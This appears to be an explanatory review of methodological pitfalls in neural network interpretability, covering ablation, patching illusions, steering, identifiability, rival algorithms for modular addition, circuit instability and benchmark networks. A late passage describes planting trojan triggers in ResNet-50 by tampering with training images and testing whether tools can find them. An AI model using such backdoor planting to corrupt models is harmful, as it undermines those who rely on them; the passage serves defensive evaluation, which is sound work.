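where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

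The researchers ablated units one at a time in three image networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, which is close to none. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ordinary photographs, removing selective units was no more damaging than removing others. (They set the units to zero because setting them to their average did more damage, whereas Wang and colleagues found zero ablation too noisy in GPT-2.)

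This experiment could have underestimated the units' importance because it measured the damage over all classes together. A later study from 2018 found that removing selective units hurt particular classes, though not always the one the unit responded to most, and often improved others. Several units might also do the same job, so removing any one of them would have little effect.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these problems by changing how networks are trained:

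loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one network, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made all the networks worse. The researchers also checked whether the selectivity had just moved from single units into mixtures of units. The highest selectivity they could find in any mixture fell too, except in the last two layers, where it barely changed.

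A network can therefore learn to classify images without selective units. But an ordinary network might still depend on the ones it has, as InceptionV1 might depend on its dog-head unit. The studies also measured selectivity for whole classes, not for simpler features such as curves.

### Later layers that compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, began to copy the name. They suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout.

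Researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the answer when everything else stays the same. Its total effect is how much the final logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation should also disrupt the later layers.

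Later layers made up for part of the loss in two ways. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer directly added 2.0 to the answer's logit, later layers would restore 1.4, and the ablation would lower the logit by only 0.6. A researcher who judged the layer by that drop alone would credit it with less than a third of its normal contribution.

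It isn't clear why a network should learn to survive damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break parts of the network, which would make backups useful, but they call this conjecture. They experimented only on whole layers of one model, with one kind of factual question, so the 70% may not apply elsewhere, though the distinction between total and direct effects does. The total effect measures what would happen if someone removed the layer, and the direct effect is closer to what the layer contributes when nothing is missing.

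### Patches that work through an inactive path

Compensation can make an important part look unimportant. A patch can also make an unimportant part look important, particularly when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on inputs A and B extend along it, the patched activation is

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

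Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to work by hand to show what can go wrong. For an input x, its three units have the activations x, 0 and x. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it always equals x. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, even though it carries the input, and unit 2 would affect the output if it were not always zero.

We can patch from a run on 5, with activations (5, 0, 5), into a run on 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), along an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. This adds 2 to each of these units. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the mixture carried the input. But of these two units, only unit 1 differed between the runs. The patch transferred half of that difference to unit 2, which does nothing in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Patching units 1 and 2 in full would have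 exposed it, since that gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using a method that searches for the direction that best produces a desired change when patched. In an MLP that contributes very little to the indirect-object task, the method found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names. When they applied it to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, it found a direction that held up in further tests. They therefore don't reject the method, but argue that many MLPs contain misleading directions like the first one.

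Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, these patches reveal real facts about how a network spreads information over its units. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that the next set of weights ignores, and counts the direction as an illusion if patching the rest has a much smaller effect. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to unit 3 of the small network, which does carry the signal, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

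That number depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled to length 1. Makelov and colleagues' code does this, and Wu and colleagues expected it to make the drop larger. Instead, the calculation gives an output of 5, so the drop disappears. The misleading mixture of units 1 and 2 then also gives 5, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this network, though not quite for the reason they give.

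Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Patching the supposedly misleading directions in MLPs made the model give the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although it does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the logit difference fell, which can change a lot without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues, who had seen about 85% in another model, regard 4% as a failure to find anything. This weakens the evidence that such patches fool researchers in practice. The small network still shows that a patch can have exactly the predicted effect through a unit that is inactive on every real input, which matters to anyone studying how a network handles real inputs.

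### Editing a fact away from where it seems to be stored

Researchers have often tested a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model at that location. To locate the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they can add random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer best recovers the answer "Paris". They then change that layer's weights so that the model answers "Rome". If the edit works, it seems to confirm the location.

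Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict which layer was best to edit. They point out that a successful edit alone doesn't show that the location was necessary, or that editing works better where the evidence for storage is stronger. To test either claim, researchers have to edit other places too.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that a common kind of edit, which makes the simplest possible change to one layer's weights, is roughly equivalent to patching a single direction. Such an edit can therefore work through a normally inactive path in a layer that never held the fact. A successful edit shows only that a layer can control the answer. The original locations could still be right, since a fact could be stored in one layer and be easier to override in another.

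### Pushing activations outside their normal range

Researchers using steering also have to decide how strongly to change a latent. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, effective steering could require setting a latent to as much as ten times its highest observed value. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a reason in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven families of open language models they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers tend to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. It developed during training in the models whose checkpoints the researchers could examine.

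To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, researchers multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, though this correction began to weaken once the contribution was more than about double its normal size. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed in its direction instead, much like the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found.

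Of the fifty strongest directions in a layer's contribution, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. If a researcher steers gently along a direction that the next layer cancels, almost none of the change remains, and the direction will seem to have no influence. Steering hard enough to have an effect may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about what the direction normally does. Patrawala and colleagues warn that their most extreme settings create such states. They didn't test whether this cancellation is why strong steering is needed, so that explanation remains a hypothesis.

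The same intervention can also have different effects on different inputs. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which steering failed on some examples and had unintended effects on others. They object that many interventions on features change several behaviours at once, so even a reliable change in the intended behaviour doesn't show that the feature is specific to that behaviour.

### Controls

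Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, trace such problems to unstated assumptions. A claim based on patching usually assumes that the chosen parts include every route the information takes, that the patch doesn't open a new route, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in another 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the people who checked those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

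Researchers can test some of these assumptions directly, and each failure needs its own control.

| What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|
| A selective unit doesn't matter | Ablate it, measure the damage to each class separately, and compare with ablating other units |
| Later layers hide a part's importance | Measure the direct effect as well as the total effect, and ablate likely backups together |
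| A patch works through an inactive path | Patch the whole component too, and look for separate evidence that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs |
| A circuit's score depends on the ablation | Report several kinds of ablation, the task each one implies, and the spread over individual inputs |
| A successful edit seems to confirm a location | Make the same edit in other layers |
| Steering pushes the network into an unnatural state | Try a range of strengths, including ones that occur on real inputs, and compare with random directions of the same size |

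## When several explanations fit the same evidence

Good controls rule out many bad explanations, but more than one explanation may remain. Suppose two dogs stand on a scale together and the reading wobbles around 30 kg. Averaging many readings removes the wobble, which is statistical noise, but you still can't tell what each dog weighs, because 10 + 20 and 15 + 15 give the same total. Statisticians say the individual weights are not identifiable from the total. To find them, the owner has to weigh one dog alone or make an extra assumption, such as that the dogs weigh the same.

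*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to neural networks. A researcher chooses a set of allowed explanations, such as all possible circuits, and a set of questions, such as what the network outputs when someone switches off a given unit. Each explanation has an average error on those questions. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the allowed explanations as well as on the network. As with the dogs, more data of the same kind cannot make the explanation identifiable.

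### Two units with the same signal

The paper includes an example small enough to check by hand. Let X be 1 if a picture contains a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Units A and B both copy X, and the network reports a dog if either unit is on:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

If two units, A and B, carry the same signal, switching off either one alone doesn't change the network's output, because the other still carries it. A researcher who switches off one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters.

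A researcher who looks for a circuit will have the opposite problem, because A alone, B alone, and the two together would all pass Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test. Asking for the smallest circuit rules out the pair, but simplicity gives no reason to choose A over B because the two units are interchangeable.

Forcing a unit on when there is no dog distinguishes between the explanations. This is the same as patching in the unit's activation from a picture of a dog.

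| Proposed circuit | Correct on ordinary pictures? | Output for an empty street if A is forced on | Output for an empty street if B is forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | No | No dog | No dog |
| A only | Yes | Dog | No dog |
| B only | Yes | No dog | Dog |
| Both units | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| The real network | – | Dog | Dog |

Only the circuit with both units predicts both results. Without the patching experiments, researchers could honestly have reported only that either unit may be enough, not that the circuit is A.

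*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, and distinguishes it from underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, a probe that can combine 1,000 units can usually fit the labels of 100 pictures perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the resulting probes will label new pictures differently. To address underspecification, the paper suggests allowing fewer explanations, for instance by limiting the probe to a few units or penalising large weights. For overdetermination, it suggests testing the network in more varied ways, usually with more targeted interventions.

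Mixing up the remedies can produce a wrong answer. Limiting the circuit above to one unit would have done so, since the true circuit has two. Asking fewer questions doesn't help either. If some explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions cannot reduce the number of explanations that do, and may increase it. We also knew which interventions to try in the two-unit network, but finding them in a large network, where backup routes may operate only on some inputs, is an unsolved problem.

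### Addition on a clock face

The clearest case of researchers revising an early explanation involves modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and learned to add the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

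The team concluded that the network had learned to add angles. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. In general, the network represents a number a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

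sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On the clock face, the sum 10 + 3 gives 1 o'clock a score of 1, 2 o'clock a score of 0.87 and 7 o'clock a score of −1. With 113 numbers and only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

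Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for their explanation. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and when the team replaced the logits with the formula's values, the error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. They also found that most units in the MLP layer were close to products of waves in a and b, as the identities require.

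### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and asked whether similar networks always learn it. The Clock has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. A transformer can do this with attention, since the attention weights can depend on one input and multiply the other. The researchers trained a version with constant attention weights, so the attention layer could only add the inputs, but the network still learned modular addition perfectly.

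They called its algorithm the Pizza. It places a and b on the same circle as before but takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The score for an answer c is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

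which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b.

On the clock face, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1 o'clock. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because the midpoint of 10 and 3 is close to the centre. The Pizza fails completely for opposite hours, because 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint but different answers. The real network compensated by using several circles with different weak spots. With only one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time.

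Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to test for the Pizza. They measured how much the logit of the right answer varied among pairs with the same difference, and divided this by how much it varied across all pairs. The Pizza should score near 0, because pairs with the same difference share the same factor. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. They also compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs. Changing either point has the same effect in the Pizza, which depends only on their sum, whereas in the Clock the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard one.

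The researchers also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula could easily have attributed the rest to noise. The researchers avoided this mistake, which more data would not have corrected, by comparing the two formulas on a question where their predictions differed.

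These two algorithms did not account for every network. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and some appeared to mix the two. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. They left the other solutions largely unexplained.

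### Attempts to reunite them

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general strategy. They compared this strategy to using the Chinese remainder theorem to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a list of candidates, and only 10 is on both lists.

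A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors other than 1, so the networks group numbers approximately. A unit with a given frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each group contains the right answer along with some wrong ones, and the right answer scores highest when several frequencies are combined. The team found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. As the theory predicted, the number of frequencies grew only in proportion to the logarithm of P.

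This account covers more networks partly because it is less specific. It doesn't settle whether a network multiplies waves or averages points, the question Zhong and colleagues asked. However, McCracken and colleagues also found that units in the first layer after the inputs are combined are better described as sums of waves than as products, contrary to Nanda and colleagues.

An overlapping team went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks trained in the ordinary way do not learn the Clock at all. In their model, the input to each of these units, before ReLU, is

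cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the unit learns. If the shifts are equal, this is the same as

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

which contains the Pizza's factor for the difference between a and b.

To test this, the team downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues and plotted the inputs to all the units that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas the Clock algorithm would have produced a ring. The same method found four dimensions in a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, so it can detect a different arrangement. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the distribution of shifts was nearly the same with constant attention as with ordinary attention.

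This strongly challenges the idea that attention multiplies the inputs. But it doesn't invalidate Zhong and colleagues' measurements, and scores of 0.17 and 0.85 are far apart. The two kinds of network may begin with the same disc and differ in how well later weights remove the effect of the difference between a and b. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers.

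Researchers on all sides still accept much of the 2023 explanation, including that many of these networks place numbers on circles, use a few frequencies, and favour the answer at which the waves line up. The dispute is about how the network combines a and b in the middle step. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities, which fairly describes the overall method but leaves out this dispute.

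### Counting the rivals

Modular addition took years to sort out because people had to think of each rival explanation. In a small enough network, a computer can list them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as

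(x or y) and not (x and y)

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

The researchers searched in both of the usual ways. They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the logical steps its units could be carrying out, given their activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They then worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. They tested each match by patching, as Geiger and colleagues did with the network that adds three numbers. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places combined.

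As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm matched the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

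These totals somewhat overstate the problem. They count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and they count circuits separately even when they differ by a single superfluous connection. But the two XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps, and a demanding causal test could not distinguish between them.

Realistic networks are harder to assess because nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, examined only its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. They concede that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size should explain why.

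*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing methods for matching algorithms to networks can, in general, find a match even in a random network. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

This is possible because the researcher also has to choose a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. A random network usually produces different activations for every input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's next step itself, even if the network doesn't compute it. Allowing only simple translations, such as reading a value along a straight direction, prevents this. But then the result depends on the assumption that the network stores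 its values that way, which isn't always true.

### Circuits that change with the data

For large models, researchers can at least repeat an analysis under slightly different conditions and check whether the answer changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this for a popular family of automatic circuit-finding methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which first appeared in October 2025. These methods estimate how much each connection matters on each input, average the estimates, and keep the connections with the highest scores. The researchers applied them to GPT-2 small and two one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2, on three language tasks.

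The researchers drew 100 new datasets at random from each original one, so that some examples appeared several times and others not at all, and used each new dataset to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. When the researchers used fresh examples or reworded the prompts instead, the overlap was about 0.8.

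Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. On a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two reasonable settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections, and the circuits shared only three. Yet they were about equally good, each giving a different answer from the full model on roughly 20% of inputs. This is close to what we would expect if several explanations fit. Comparing the same model's circuits on the indirect-object task is less informative. Those circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs, so they were poor explanations and their differences matter less.

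The instability was present before the effects were averaged. The researchers calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each input, and its standard deviation across inputs was typically about half its mean. When they used a fast approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard don't treat this instability as proof that the circuits aren't identifiable. Some of it is ordinary noise, which more examples or better approximations would reduce. Circuits that differ only because each search used too few examples should converge as the datasets grow, but circuits that fit equally well may not. The researchers recommend reporting how much the circuits overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Other circuits may still fit as well as one that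 passes that threshold, since a method may pick the same circuit every time just because of how it searches.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The same question applies to SAEs, because researchers often hope that SAE latents are the network's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their features.

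Leask and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. According to Lin and Liu, Leask's team moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model, and found that about a third of the larger SAE's latents were missing from the smaller one. The team also found that many latents in the larger SAE could be broken down into combinations of simpler ones.

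Lin and Liu go too far when they conclude from this that the choice of dictionary is arbitrary. A smaller dictionary may leave features out because it has no room for them. Even dictionaries of the same size could differ because each is incomplete. If a network had a million features and each SAE found 131,000 of them, the two lists could differ a great deal without either containing a mistake. Incompleteness is a weaker explanation for the breakdown into simpler latents, because that breakdown suggests there may be no natural point at which to stop dividing.

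Even if SAEs trained with different seeds agreed on their features, those features could still be wrong. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less consistent across seeds than SAEs trained with the older penalty on latent strengths. But in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, TopK SAEs recovered far more of the planted features than the other designs did. The two sets of experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

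### What follows from having rivals

Together, these results support an argument against reading too much into a successful explanation:

1. Researchers accept an explanation because it passes certain tests, such as reproducing the network's output or predicting the effect of a patch.
2. Several incompatible explanations often pass the same tests.
3. If incompatible explanations pass a test equally well, the test gives no reason to believe one of them over the others.
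4. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that the network works in one of these ways and not another.

Direct evidence that rival explanations are common comes only from small networks. In large networks, the instability of circuits and dictionaries makes it likely that rivals are common but doesn't prove it. Researchers who accept that rival explanations exist can respond in three ways, which either dispute the conclusion or accept it and work within its limits.

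One option is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the evidence equally well. This gets around step 3 because the reason for choosing doesn't come from the test. It works when one candidate is much simpler than the rest. It leaves a tie in the two-unit network, and Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained in their experiments even after they chose the smallest circuits. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Training doesn't necessarily favour the mechanism that people find simplest, either. In Wang and colleagues' work on indirect objects, the simpler circuit reproduced the output better but left out the backup heads.

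Another reply is that many rival explanations are compatible. Relabelling a unit's "on" state as "off" changes nothing of substance, and the definition of identifiability already allows researchers to ignore such differences. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. McCracken and colleagues reply in this way for modular addition, treating the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one strategy.

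It is hard to decide which differences between explanations to ignore, because a difference that is unimportant for predicting a network's output can be crucial for changing the network. Units A and B are perfectly interchangeable, so saying that the circuit is A gives the same predictions on ordinary pictures as saying that it is B. But someone who believed the circuit was A and switched off A to stop the network from detecting dogs would fail, because B would still detect them.

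The last reply is that the conclusion is true but doesn't matter. On this view, an explanation is a tool for predicting and controlling a network, and people can use more than one tool. Wu and colleagues defended their patching method partly on these grounds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also sympathetic to this view, but adds that a useful explanation still needs comparison with random networks and an estimate of its uncertainty. It also points out that researchers who want the one true algorithm need identifiability even more, because the evidence has to single that algorithm out.

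When several explanations fit the same evidence, one of them can still be useful for a specific, tested purpose. Someone whose circuit correctly predicts which edits will remove a behaviour may not care that another circuit does so too. But usefulness in tested cases is not enough on its own to justify relying on an explanation to predict what a model would do in unfamiliar circumstances, because explanations that agree on every available example can disagree on the next one.

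### Whether papers state their assumptions

Readers can judge such replies only if researchers explain why their evidence should favour one explanation. Audits by Lin and Liu found no section on causal assumptions in a set of ten papers or in a larger set of 30, which suggests that many researchers do not explain this. In the larger set, between 19 and 26 papers also treated a good test score as enough to establish the cause. The count depends on how disagreements between the two people who classified the papers are resolved.

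These counts are rough, because the coders did not read the full papers. Lin and Liu also chose the papers instead of sampling at random, so the counts don't indicate how common the practice is in the field. The coders agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging whether each one disclosed its assumptions fully, partly or not at all. That is 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

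The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it covered their main text, although it relied on one coder. Lin and Liu want authors to list each assumption, say why they believe it, and name a result that would count against it. For example, a paper that treats an SAE's latents as the network's own features would have to state that assumption, and its authors could begin to test it by retraining the SAE with a different seed.

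## Tests with known answers and against simpler methods

Even when several explanations fit the same evidence, researchers can test a method on a network whose workings they already know because someone built them in. They can also test whether the method does a practical job better than a simpler one, without settling whether its explanations are true.

A method can pass one test and fail the other. A probe for dogs can be useful for sorting photographs even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. A program that finds every planted circuit may still not help someone repair a real model.

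### Networks compiled from programs

The surest way to know what algorithm a network uses is to write the algorithm into it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two main kinds of instruction match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. One kind changes each position in a text separately, as an MLP does, and the other collects information from several positions, as attention does.

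Their main example, which Miller and colleagues used to test circuit-finding methods, is a program that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The activations have 14 dimensions, each with a known meaning: one holds the mark, one holds the running share, and the other twelve describe the input. A method is therefore wrong if it reports that the network stores the mark somewhere else.

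Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones because every variable gets its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by training compressed versions with fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with six dimensions. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The original network used a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. The compressed network no longer followed the program exactly, so the researchers could no longer use the program as a known answer. They recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

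### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a known program to a part of the network. During training, they patched the same step in both the program and the network, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. This turned Geiger and colleagues' test of the adding network into a training objective.

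A network can meet that objective and still do something the program doesn't mention. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one part of the network does exactly that, while two parts have no assigned step and one adds x and the other subtracts it. The output is always right, and patching the assigned part always has the predicted effect, but patching just one of the other two would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the unassigned parts during training and penalise any change in the output.

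They built 86 networks this way, 85 from small programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They used 16 of them to compare five automatic circuit-finding methods. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random connection in the true circuit above a random connection outside it. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by patching, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, the two methods did about equally well. Attribution patching, a gradient-based method, did poorly in its plain form but did as well as ACDC when it used integrated gradients.

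These networks resemble ordinary trained ones more than compiled ones do, for example in how their weights are distributed, but they have peculiarities that could affect the ranking. Their gradients were very small, possibly because the researchers trained them until they passed every patching test, and this may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Setting parts outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) also changed the output, although patching them did not. Gupta and colleagues say this might mean the circuits are not entirely the true ones, though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

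Another difference is that each network does only one small task, and its training discourages backup routes like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues accept that success on their networks may not carry over to large models, but they argue that failure does, because a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't find it in something more complicated. That argument is persuasive for methods based on patching, but less so for the gradient methods, which may have failed for a reason specific to these networks.

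### Image networks with planted flaws

It is easy to plant a single flaw in a large network, though planting a whole algorithm is hard. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve such flaws, called trojans, in ResNet-50 by tampering with a small fraction of its training images. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a particular trigger.

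| Trigger | Example | How often the four flaws of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A visual style applied to the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that is really in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers first tested 16 ways of making saliency maps. They made the task easy by using images that already contained a pasted trigger. A good map should mark the trigger, since it causes the wrong answer. Most of the methods did little better than an edge detector, if at all. Guided Backprop had also compared poorly with this kind of baseline in 2018.

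The researchers then tested nine methods that compute or assemble images to reveal what triggers a given answer. People saw ten images from a method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method. No method helped people choose the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Feature visualisation in its 2017 form showed no convincing success. Most of the better methods came from research on fooling networks. Visualising the inner units that contribute most to the wrong answer helped less than visualising the output unit for that answer. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find flaws by inspecting units one at a time.

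Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because networks learn them unusually strongly. Real investigators also don't get a list of eight options. But twelve flaws are a small sample, and Casper and colleagues do not think failing this test makes a tool worthless for other purposes.

### Published explanations as answer keys

Researchers can avoid artificial networks by checking whether a method reproduces what experts have already found in natural ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 this way in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The agent received the parts of a known circuit, ran its own patching experiments and described what each part does. A second model, GPT-5, then compared the descriptions with those in the published studies of six circuits. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but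 Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust that result.

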